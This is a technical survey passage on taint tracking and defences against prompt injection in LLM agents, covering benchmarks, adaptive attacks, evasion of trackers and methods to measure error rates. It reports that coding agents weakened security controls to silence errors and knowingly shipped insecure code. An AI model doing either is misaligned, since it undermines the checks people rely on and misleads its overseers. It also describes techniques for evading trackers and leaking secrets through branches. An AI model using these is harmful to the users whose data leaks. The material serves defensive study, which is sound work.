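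A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. The percentages for the three stronger models fit a total of 190 flows rather than 200, possibly because the test left out one framework. With that total, NeuroTaint would have reported 104 flows with Opus 4.6. If it still caught 93.5% of the flows that happened, about 111 happened and the agent prevented the other 79. But the flows that get past a strong model may also be harder to trace, in which case more than 111 happened and NeuroTaint missed a larger share of them. Finding out would require labeling each run by what the agent did.

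### Near-perfect scores on InjecAgent

Both tools missed little and raised no false alarms on InjecAgent, an older benchmark of injection attacks. On its basic set of about 1,170 scenarios, recall was 98.9% for NeuroTaint and 98.5% for the baseline. On a set with stronger attacks, it was 100% for NeuroTaint and 99.7% for the baseline.

InjecAgent's labels mark whether the agent did something unsafe, not whether data flowed from a source to a sink. Its tasks are also very simple, with an average of one step and two tools, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculated in *AgentDyn*. In tasks this simple, a path from a source to a sink is nearly always the attack, so a rule that reports every such path looks excellent. The same rule had a precision of 50.5% on TaintBench, where half the scenarios were harmless and most of those still contained a source and a sink.

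Both tools had 97.4% recall and 62.3% precision on 79 cases from ToolEmu, another benchmark with labels for unsafe actions. Neither benchmark can distinguish careful tracking from a crude rule.

### An estimate with a chosen miss rate

*Sightline*, from November 2026, describes a way to set in advance the error rate of a tracker that has to estimate which inputs mattered. The tool runs a recorded model call through a model once and measures the attention from the output to each input. From labelled examples, it learns which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input. It then chooses a threshold at which it should miss no more than a set share of real flows.

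Xu and colleagues tested the tool on 120 tool calls from attacked AgentDojo runs, allowing a miss rate of 5%. Compared with conservative labels, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of real flows. Under a policy like that of FIDES, none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got through, but with so few calls, the true rate of such calls getting through could be as high as 10%.

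These numbers are more useful than NeuroTaint's for someone who wants to reduce label creep, because the miss rate was a design choice. But the limit on misses holds only on average and only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, and an attacker has a strong incentive to write text that doesn't.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look much better than it is. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites 12 published defences meant to make the model resist injections or to detect them. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but when other researchers designed attacks for each one, most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time.

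In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against permission rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can extend them during the run. Progent does not track where data came from.

The researchers ran their tests on part of AgentDojo and used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the rules. Their adaptive attack described the malicious action as a routine, already approved step, in the hope that the model would extend the rules to allow it. The table shows attack success averaged over three runs.

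| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one template, with eight user tasks from each group. They suggest that the polite wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent reduced task completion under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

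The test is at most mildly encouraging for taint trackers. Trackers like FIDES also make the final check in ordinary code, where persuasive wording has no effect. But the attack targeted a model that writes permission rules, and FIDES has no such model. An attack on a tracker would target other weak points, such as a database that drops labels, a question whose answer selects a branch, or a user who endorses data too readily. The Progent experiment didn't test any of these.

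### Adaptive tests of trackers

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran a larger test that included two defences that do track where data came from. One was CaMeL. The other was ROPE, which blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content rather than from the user. In each of six rounds, a strong model rewrote the injection after seeing how often earlier versions had succeeded. These are the results on three groups of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o mini, including PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions:

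| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

Rewriting the injection defeated the filter but made little difference to the trackers, as expected, since neither bases its output on the wording. Adaptive attacks can score below fixed ones here because Ma and colleagues required the search to produce a new injection, even if an old one worked better.

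Across five models, the adaptive attack succeeded against CaMeL at most 1.8% of the time, and every success was in the travel tasks. Some of these successes may be scoring errors. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that AgentDojo counts one travel attack as successful if the agent merely quotes hotel reviews word for word.

This is the best available evidence that trackers withstand an attacker who can only change the wording, but it has two weaknesses. Several members of the team also built ROPE, and the attacker never learned which defence was in place, so had no particular reason to search for places where labels get lost.

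In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested attempts to evade the tracking. Their system follows labels through a group of cooperating agents and blocks forbidden paths, such as a password reaching an outgoing email. Fixed rules determine how the labels spread, but a language model assigns the labels and summarises the evidence at each step.

The researchers tried to evade the system by hiding the signs that lead to a label, splitting the harmful task between agents, or disguising the tool or its target. Attack success rose from 12.7% without evasion to between 20.9% and 24.5%. The system reconstructed 80% of harmful paths on average, down from about 90% without evasion, so the share of missed paths roughly doubled. It also wrongly flagged 4.6% to 7.2% of harmless tasks, depending on the benchmark. Disguising the tool or target was the most effective evasion, which suggests checking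 how a tracker recognises its sinks.

*A2M* (2026) also found that an optimised attack succeeded in some cases against a policy modelled on FIDES. For any of these defences, a low success rate for fixed attacks is best treated as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Open-ended tasks in AgentDyn

AgentDojo may also underestimate false alarms, since its tasks are mostly predictable. Li, Wen and colleagues counted only six tasks, out of 97, that require the agent to change its plan along the way. They built AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, so that every task would require such a change. Its tasks take seven steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and each includes at least one outside instruction that the agent has to follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. An agent can't complete these tasks if its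 defence treats all outside instructions as hostile.

With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. Progent reduced attack success to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 6.7% of tasks. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded and the agent completed no tasks on any of the four models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't adapt to what the agent finds. So the result is evidence against planning everything in advance, not a measure of the accuracy of CaMeL's labels.

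Ma and colleagues' results for ROPE on the same benchmark are more promising. With ROPE, an agent using GPT-4o mini completed 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Checking the origin of a few sensitive arguments therefore seems to restrict an agent much less than fixing its plan, although nobody outside the team that built ROPE has confirmed this.

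AgentDyn is less informative about security. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its attacks are weak against the newest models, so a low attack success rate may be due to the model rather than the defence. Telling the two apart requires running the same model without the defence.

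## Judging orchestration code that a model wrote

CaMeL and SPA have a model write a new program for each request, and coding assistants write much of the software that companies keep using. A taint tracker runs on this code like any other, but its reports deserve less trust if the model read an outsider's text before writing the code, because that text may have shaped the program.

| Origin of the code | What the model had read | Tracking results that still apply |
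| --- | --- | --- |
| A model writes it and people review it before deployment | Trusted instructions and the company's own code | Those for ordinary programs, if the review is thorough |
| A model writes it for one request, before any outside data arrives | The user's request and trusted tool descriptions | Those for fixed plans, such as SPA's |
| A model writes or edits it after reading untrusted text | Text that an outsider may have written | Only those that don't depend on the program being honest |

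A coding assistant can move from the first row to the third without anyone noticing. If it reads a stranger's bug report before changing a deployed program, the change belongs in the third row until someone has reviewed it. In one example from *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a to-do comment was enough to change what a model wrote. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to let user input set administrator attributes, but wrote that code when the request appeared as a comment in a file it was completing. Across ten open-weight models, susceptibility to such comments varied little with size, specialisation or release date.

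### Flaws in code written before deployment

If the model read nothing untrusted, nobody hostile had a chance to disguise a flow, so the good-faith argument for ignoring branches largely holds. In that case, the study of 56 JavaScript programs is still a reasonable guide to what explicit tracking can find. But model-written code contains many flaws that no taint tracker is designed to find.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 deployed web applications in which AI agents had written at least 90% of the code. AI agents searched for flaws, and two of the researchers checked each candidate against the source code and the live site. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, and 182 of the applications (91%, with an interval of 86% to 94%) had at least one.

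Injection, the class that suits taint tracking best, accounted for 199 of the flaws (17%) and appeared in 54% of the applications. Broken access control was the largest class, with 339 flaws. It usually means that the code doesn't check whether a user may see or change something, and a tracker can't report a missing check because it isn't a data flow. Some flaws in the other classes also involve untrusted data reaching a sink, so the share a tracker could detect may be a little higher than 17%, but even a perfect tracker would probably leave most of the flaws undetected.

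The researchers also recreated the situations in which 70 of the flaws had arisen. They gave newer models the same work, three times under each of eight set-ups, and checked whether the flaw came back. These are six of the set-ups:

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back (of 210) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, non-expert prompt | 54 (25.7%) |
| Same, with a request for code "ready for production" | 23 (11.0%) |
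| Same, with added security instructions for the agent | 25 (11.9%) |
| Same, with a detailed technical prompt | 96 (45.7%) |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) with the short prompt | 83 (39.5%) |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) with the short prompt | 55 (26.2%) |

The detailed prompt did worst, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement. The same problem could affect orchestration code, where developers are likely to specify every step.

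In 100 of the study's 1,186 cases, the agent caused the flaw by weakening a security control to make an error go away. When the researchers recreated nine of these cases with the short prompt, the flaw came back in 13 of 27 runs. This cause matters particularly for taint tracking because a blocked tool call looks like one more error to a coding agent, which could fix it by adding an endorsement or deleting a label. The tracker's policy, its rules and its list of endorsements should therefore be in files that the agent can't edit. If a model helped to write the rules, somebody also needs to know what that model had read.

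*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, in which agents had to add 186 features to real Python projects. The features were chosen because human programmers had once implemented them with a security flaw. The most capable agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised that share to 15.1%.

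Newer models do better. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that, in a rerun for the security company Endor Labs, 87.2% of solutions worked and 37.4% both worked and were secure, after removing those that the model had memorised or looked up. The share of working solutions with a flaw fell from 79% to about 57%, although the two tests didn't score exactly the same tasks. Neither figure is a flaw rate for average code, because people had previously got every one of these features wrong.

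The closest study to orchestration code is *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), which examines routine automation scripts written by ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Every script had exploitable flaws, and 9 of the 17 types of flaw appeared in code from all three assistants. However, Claude Code did the security review, so the result depends on one model's judgement of what counts as exploitable.

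These studies are good evidence that model-written code needs checking, but they don't show that it has more flaws than code written by people, because none of them had people write the same programs for comparison.

### How much of it anyone reviews

The first row of the table assumes someone reviews the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests (proposed code changes) to AI. Reviewers couldn't keep up, because the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

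| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

About half of all pull requests were approved by a human without a comment, roughly the same share as before. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but we can't tell from the records. Once the researchers controlled for author, month and size, AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, so the decline in human review affected all code. The data come from only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

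The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality. But it is weak evidence about taint tracking, because an edit can break the tracking without changing what the program does, for example by replacing a lookup with an `if` statement. Nobody has a reason to reverse such an edit, and a reviewer in a hurry is unlikely to catch it.

Automated review helps somewhat. In *Broken by Default*, a study by two founders of a security company (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), models recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws in their own code when asked to review it. But a model that recognises a flaw may not fix it. Deng and colleagues found that in 90 of the 434 replays in which a flaw came back, the agent had acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

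A useful review of orchestration code has to cover every source and sink, every endorsement, and every branch that leads to a sensitive action. If nobody has checked those, it is safer not to rely on the results for ordinary programs, no matter who approved the change.

### Scripts written from trusted input alone

When a model writes a program for one request before any outside data arrives, the program's labels start out correct. Its constants come from the user or the developer, and untrusted data enters only through tool calls, where the tracker can label it. The results for SPA and other fixed plans apply directly to such programs, including the problem that a false answer can select the wrong branch.

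SPA checks both sides of every branch, which is especially useful for long plans. In the computer-use plans that Foerster and colleagues studied, roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't execute in a given run.

The hard part is making sure that the model saw only trusted input. The model reads tool descriptions, including those from someone else's server, and *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) cites research in which a malicious description took over an agent's choice of tools. Error messages can also contain untrusted text. If a plan fails and the program sends the model the error so that it can try again, the error may quote a badly formed email, and the next plan then no longer comes from trusted input alone.

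Agents increasingly act by writing code, even when nobody asks for a fixed plan. *RubricRefine* (2026) defines code mode as the model writing code that calls tools, branches on their results and keeps intermediate values. *Beyond Plain MCP* reports that code did at least as well as structured tool calls for 11 of 14 models in one comparison. Structured calls are still the dominant interface in deployed agents, according to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026).

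Code mode can make tracking easier because a script can pass one tool's result straight to the next tool. The text then never enters the model's context, and an ordinary tracker can follow it from variable to variable. But an agent often writes several scripts for one task. If the model reads untrusted output from the first script before writing the second, the second belongs in the third row of the table.

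Developers can delay that point by telling the model what form each tool's result will take, so that it has less need to print a result just to see its form. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, declaring these forms changed the success rate of code mode by up to 40 percentage points for some agents, though others didn't benefit. So declaring them may be worthwhile even without the security benefit.

### When untrusted text has shaped the program

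The argument against relying on explicit tracking in the third case has four steps:

1. As with any model call, the output gets the combined label of the whole context.
2. In this case the output is a program. An outsider's text could have influenced any constant or branch in it, as well as what the model left out, such as a check on the recipient.
3. An ordinary tracker treats constants in the source code as trusted, on the assumption that a trusted developer typed them.
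4. A constant that came from an outsider therefore starts without a label. The tracker can apply every propagation rule correctly from then on and still miss the flow.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to write the email-forwarding program and lets it search the mailbox for the current on-call address. An outsider has sent an email claiming that the address has changed. The model believes it and writes:

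```python
ARCHIVE = "archive@example.com"
ON_CALL = "on-call@example.net"   # copied from the outsider's email

def forward(email):
    urgent = ask_isolated_model(email.body)
    recipient = ARCHIVE
    if urgent:
        recipient = ON_CALL
    send(to=recipient, text=email.subject)
```

The code that runs differs only in one address, which now ends in `.net`. If four of 40 emails are urgent, an explicit tracker lets the program send four subject lines to the outsider. It would also let a one-line script send a digest of the inbox to `ON_CALL`, if the model had written that instead.

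| Tracker | Four urgent emails | The other 36 | One-line digest script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit flows only | Sent to the outsider | Sent to the archive | Sent to the outsider |
| Adds observable implicit flows | Refused | Sent to the archive | Sent to the outsider |
| Also labels the program itself | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Taint tracking that follows branches stops the four urgent messages, but for the wrong reason, since it would also refuse messages to the real on-call address. A developer would therefore probably have endorsed the choice between the two addresses. That endorsement made sense when both addresses came from the developer, but here it would let messages to the outsider's address through.

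The security conditions defined earlier don't cover this case either, because they compare runs of one fixed program, c. Let g(s) be the program that the model writes after reading the emails in s, and ignore the model's randomness. Non-interference for the whole process then requires:

> out(g(s), s) = out(g(s′), s′) for every pair s ≈ s′.

A tracker inside g(s) can't establish this, because it observes only the program the model wrote, not the programs the model would have written after reading other emails.

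The cautious rule gives the program the combined label of the model's context. Every constant in the program and the program-counter label start with this label, so everything the program computes, writes or sends is at least as restricted. Some existing tools could apply the rule with few changes. For instance, the checker by Girrens and Wang already gives the program-counter label a starting value tied to the query, and could set that value to untrusted.

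Secrets need the same caution, because an outsider who can influence the code can choose to leak data through branches. This loop copies an entire secret:

```python
copy = ""
for bit in secret_bits:
    if bit == "1":
        copy += "1"
    else:
        copy += "0"
```

At the end, `copy` equals the secret, but explicit tracking gives it no label because the program built it entirely from constants. An attacker who can write the loop can leak a 128-bit key in a single run, even if each branch reveals at most one bit.

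A simple remedy is to label everything the program produces according to everything it read, without analyzing the code inside. The shell described in *Flowsh* does this. Each command starts with the label of the agent's context. The shell adds the labels of the files the command reads and the servers it contacts, then applies the combined label to the command's output and any file it changes. Branching inside the program cannot remove the label. *The LLMbda Calculus* provides theoretical support, because its proof of non-interference covers agents that run a model's replies as code.

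### What labelling the program costs

In the email example, the cautious rule blocks the 36 harmless messages to the archive along with the four dangerous ones. It also has effects after the run ends, because any file the program writes is untrusted, and so is anything that a later script computes from it. An agent that reads the web while it works on a project could make most of the project untrusted within days.

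The measurements in *Flowsh* suggest that the burden is tolerable, at least compared with getting a similar guarantee from a loose sandbox that asked for approval of every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe.

| Tasks | Reduction in approvals per completed task | Fall in task completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 office-style tasks | 5.8-fold | 7.9 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 22.5-fold | 9.7 percentage points |

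The researchers also ran 19 attack cases without any approvals and let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. No attack succeeded, though with only 19 cases the interval for the success rate runs up to 17%. This is still the right test for the third row, because the attacker in effect wrote the program. The researchers designed the office tasks themselves, so the 5.8-fold figure may not carry over to other offices.

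There are several ways to reduce the cost further:

- **Write the program first.** If the model can write the script before it reads anything untrusted, the constants and branches need no extra label. The on-call address should have come from the manager or a trusted directory.
- **Check values against a trusted list.** A policy that allows only two recipients would stop the message to `example.net` without any labels and let the archive messages through. An outsider could still influence which of the two addresses gets a message.
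- **Run the program in isolation.** *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a second agent read untrusted text and call tools within the limits of its labels. As in FIDES, the first agent receives only a labelled value that it can pass on unread.
- **Approve effects instead of code.** *Flowsh* keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer until the command has finished. If they violate the policy, the user approves or rejects them together. This is easier than predicting what a script will do, though the shell has to block a forbidden network request before it goes out, since nobody can take it back.
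- **Accept signed text.** *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or changes from an authenticated maintainer, might justify less restrictive labels. Coding agents read a great deal of documentation, so this could help a lot, but it leaves the agent exposed if someone takes over the maintainer's account.

A person can also review the finished program and endorse it, which moves it to the first row of the table. The reviewer needs to know what the model had read, because a plausible address looks the same whether it came from the manager or from a stranger. The endorsement should apply to one exact version of the code and lapse when a model edits it.

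People may not give such requests much thought. *Flowsh* cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as they receive more of them. Most of the requests may well be harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but it makes approval a poor defence on its own.

Software could compare the program's constants with the text that the model had read. This would catch the copied address, but it would miss an address that the model assembled from pieces or a check that the model left out. A match is therefore a good reason to alert the reviewer, but finding none doesn't justify removing a label.

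### The missing recall figure

A search of recent research papers found no measurement of a taint tracker's recall on model-written orchestration code, though one may exist.

*Broken by Default* gives little evidence of how much taint tracking misses. CodeQL found none of 90 proven flaws in model-written code, but those flaws were largely integer overflows, where a number grows too big for the space reserved for it, and taint tracking isn't designed to find them. Blain and Noiseux also reported flaws in 56% of the programs written from prompts about database queries, file paths and shell commands, but they didn't report CodeQL's recall on that group separately.

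Other studies cover the relevant flaws but don't look specifically at orchestration code that a model wrote. The test of TaintP2X on known vulnerabilities didn't separate code by who wrote it. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a taint analysis for Python agents that treats a model's output as a source, but it follows data only within one function at a time. Cai and colleagues measured recall for flows through an agent's conversation and memory, not through a program that the agent wrote.

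In the CodeQL experiment by Cao, Ding and Xu, refactoring silenced no alerts when the model hadn't seen them. This suggests that ordinary editing by a model may do little harm to recall, at least for static tracking in JavaScript packages.

A study could supply the missing figure as follows:

1. **Collect programs.** Several models and some human programmers write orchestration code for the same tasks, using the same tools. The models do each task three times: from trusted input alone, after reading harmless outside text, and after reading hostile text.
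2. **Fix the sources and sinks.** *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) argues that agents need a different list from web applications, with flows that cross from prompt to model to tool. The researchers should publish the list before they run any tracker.
3. **Find the true flows.** They run each program repeatedly and change one source at a time, while replaying the answers of any model call that the change doesn't affect. If what reaches a sink changes, there is a flow. They also add known flows, since rare inputs may trigger some that these runs miss.
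4. **Test the writing step too.** They have the model write each program many times with and without the outside text, and compare what the programs do. This detects influence on constants, branches and omissions.
5. **Score the trackers.** They report recall and precision separately for explicit and implicit flows, for each way of producing the code, and with and without a label on the program itself.

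The study wouldn't have to be enormous. To estimate a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points, the usual formula requires:

> n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 flows

Flows in the same program tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the required number of flows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flows per program and ρ is the correlation between them. With five flows per program and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the researchers would need about 304 flows from 61 programs for each model and each condition they wanted to report separately.

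## Measuring the error rates of your own agent

A study like that would give averages over many programs. If you run a single agent, you need the tracker's error rates on your own code, model and traffic, which you can measure with a smaller test. Real attacks are usually too rare to measure misses, so you have to plant flows that the tracker should catch. To measure false alarms, you have to record some of the agent's ordinary work, because the false alarm rate depends on what that work is.

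### Listing sources, sinks and boundaries

Measuring an agent's error rates starts with three lists: the tools whose results an outsider could influence, the tools that could do harm, and the places where data leaves the running program, which can be found with the earlier boundary checklist. The first two lists will be more complete if they are drawn from the agent's configuration and logs, since people forget some tools.

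The main choice is how to treat a tool that isn't on any list. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that somebody forgot to label. Treating an unlisted tool as both an untrusted source and a sink is safer, though it causes some extra alarms. Cai and colleagues report that the FIDES baseline found only one of the ten TaintBench flows in which data came through a seemingly trusted source or an unlabeled tool.

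A model can help sort the tools, but a person should check the result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 classify 20 tools ten times each by what they could do. The labels for the ten clear cases never changed, but five of the ten difficult tools got different labels for the type of action across runs.

### Planting known flows

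Next, connect the sinks to test accounts and send harmless data along paths you know about. For an agent that handles email, the planted flows could include:

- **Copied text:** an email suggests an address, and the agent uses it as the recipient.
- **Reworded text:** the content of an email reaches an outgoing message in different words.
- **A branch taken:** the isolated model answers yes, and the code changes the recipient.
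- **A branch not taken:** the model answers no, and the recipient stays the same.
- **Storage:** the agent saves something from an email and uses it in a later session.
- **Generated code:** a model copies an address from an email into a program that it writes.

Each kind also needs some runs that use the same tools but contain no flow. Otherwise a tracker that flags everything would get a perfect score.

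You can test the tracker with recorded model replies or a live model. With recorded replies, the flow always happens, so any miss is an error in the tracker, and you can run thousands of tests cheaply. A live model rewords text as it would in real use, but it may ignore the planted text. The error rates should therefore include only flows that happened, because prevented flows made the TaintBench recall figures for stronger models hard to interpret.

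### Recording normal traffic

You can measure false alarms by running the tracker on real work for a few weeks in a mode that raises alarms but blocks nothing. Someone then has to read the alarms, or a random sample of them, and decide whether each flow exists and breaks the policy. The trial should include memory and files that the agent has used for a long time, because they may have picked up labels that a fresh test environment lacks.

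Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how to measure the two errors separately. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode uses a model to decide which of its actions are too dangerous to run. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. The measurement problem is the same as for taint tracking, although the method is different.

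| Test data | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Blocked a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system missed real dangerous actions about three times as often as synthetic ones. The two sets contain different kinds of action, and with 52 cases the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The gap is still a good reason to include past incidents among your planted flows.

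A low false-alarm rate per call can add up to a high rate per run. At 0.4% per call, a run with 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent, so it is useful to report both rates.

### Replaying runs without one source

Some flows leave no trace in the text of a sink call. To find them, take a recorded run, replace one source's text with something neutral, and let the agent continue from there. NeuroTaint asks a model to predict the outcome of such a change. Running the agent again costs more but measures the outcome directly:

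> influence = share of replays with the sink call (original text) − share with it (neutral text)

The original and changed versions should both reuse the steps recorded before the change, so that they start from the same history. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this when it removes one document from an agent's search results. The original version should be replayed too. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses such a replay, called a paired placebo, to separate the effect of a change from chance and from the effect of restarting the agent. The replays must not send anything real, so each one should stop when the model requests the sink call.

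Suppose the agent sends a message in nine of ten replays with the original email and in two of ten with neutral text in its place. If the email made no difference, a gap that large in that direction would occur about three times in 1,000. If the agent instead sent the message in four of five replays with the email and one of five with neutral text, the corresponding chance would be about one in ten, so five replays of each version are too few to establish influence.

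It is better to compare the next sink call than the whole run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed one option from a web agent's first step. At each of the next three steps, the new run chose the same action as the original only 22% to 28% of the time. Runs that differ this much will also differ at later sinks for many reasons. If several sources contain the same instruction, it helps to replace them together as well as separately.

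### Repeating runs

An agent's results vary a lot between runs, even with identical settings. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 coding tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they looked at. The variation remained when they turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

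A majority vote over five runs, as on TaintBench, is reasonable for an audit, but it hides too many misses if the tracker is meant to block actions. If such a tracker misses a certain flow in 20% of runs, the vote has a 94% chance of counting the flow as found, while an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting through at least once. The results for a blocking tracker should therefore include the share of runs with a miss and the share of flows missed at least once.

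The next step is to break down the rates by kind of flow and by sink. With an overall recall of 95%, the tracker could be missing 5% of each kind of flow, or every flow through one database.

### Signs that the test has gone wrong

| Step | Warning sign | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists | The logs contain a tool that isn't on any list | Whether the agent can load new tools during a run |
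| Planted flows | The tracker never reports anything on one framework | Whether it receives that framework's tool calls |
| Planted flows | No attack succeeds, even with the tracker off | Whether the planted text reaches the model, and whether the agent can perform the action |
| Normal traffic | Nearly every run raises an alarm | Whether a shared file or memory has labelled everything |
| Replays | Replays of the original text rarely repeat the original call | Whether the replay restores the full history |
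| Repeats | Every run gives exactly the same text | Whether the system is returning stored replies |

Narisetty and colleagues investigated a result of this kind when no attack succeeded on AgentDojo's workspace tasks, even without a defence. In a typical run, the injected text reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question. The agent could also achieve three of the six attack goals when asked directly. The zero success rate therefore reflected the model's own resistance to the attacks, so those tasks couldn't show whether the defence worked.

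### What 300 flows without a miss can show

If the tracker misses a share p of flows, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 300, the limit is 1.0%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. The Wilson interval used earlier gives 1.3% because it allows for error in both directions. With one miss in 300, the one-sided limit rises to 1.6%.

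The 1% limit applies to the whole mix of planted flows. If the mix has six kinds with 50 flows each, the limit for any one kind is about 6%. To get a 1% limit for each kind, you would need 300 flows of each, or 1,800 in total.

The flows also have to be independent. If you run 60 flows five times each, the 300 runs still cover only 60 independent flows, so the limit is 5%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the attempts came from 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the limit could be as high as 4% instead of 0.4%.

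### Losing labels across hand-offs

Suppose data passes through five boundaries between source and sink, such as a queue or a database, and each keeps the label with an assumed probability of 0.98. If the losses are independent, the share of labels that survive is:

> 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About one label in ten disappears across the five boundaries, even though each boundary seems reliable on its own. Keeping 99% of labels would require each boundary to lose no more than about one in 500.

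Losses are often not independent. If all five boundaries use the same faulty code to convert data to text, a value that loses its label at the first would probably have lost it at the others too, so close to 98% of labels could survive the full path. Four perfect boundaries and one that loses 10% of labels would give the same 90% as the calculation above. Each boundary therefore needs to be measured separately, and the full path needs to be tested too. Showing that a loss rate is below one in 500 takes about 1,500 tests without a failure, which is practical because boundary tests don't need a model.

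### Why most alarms will be false

Let π be the share of runs that contain an attack, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is:

> precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

NeuroTaint had a recall of 93.5% and a false-alarm rate of 8% on TaintBench. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 0.94 real alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 runs, so only 1.2% of alarms would be real. Perfect recall would barely change this figure. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

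This calculation assumes that both rates carry over from the benchmark to your traffic. The false-alarm rate probably won't, since it depended heavily on TaintBench's mix of scenarios.

### What changes when someone attacks

All these estimates assume that future flows will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker has no reason to choose flows at random. Suppose one route through a database always loses its label and accounts for 0.5% of the flows you might plant. A test with 300 random flows has a 22% chance of never using that route. An attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the miss rate under attack could be 100% even though the test gave an upper limit of 1%.

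*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a similar drop in detection for a tool that looks for malicious text. The tool caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 once the attacker knew how it scored words. An attacker can study a taint tracker's rules and boundaries in the same way.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in which an adaptive attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

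It makes sense to test against an adaptive attacker separately and report the attacker's success rate for a stated number of attempts. The protocol Narisetty and colleagues propose gives the attacker full knowledge of the policy and includes attempts to forge a trusted origin, talk a user into an endorsement, and leak information through the tracker's refusals. If these attempts fail, a better attacker might still break the tracker.

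### How reliably people check alarms

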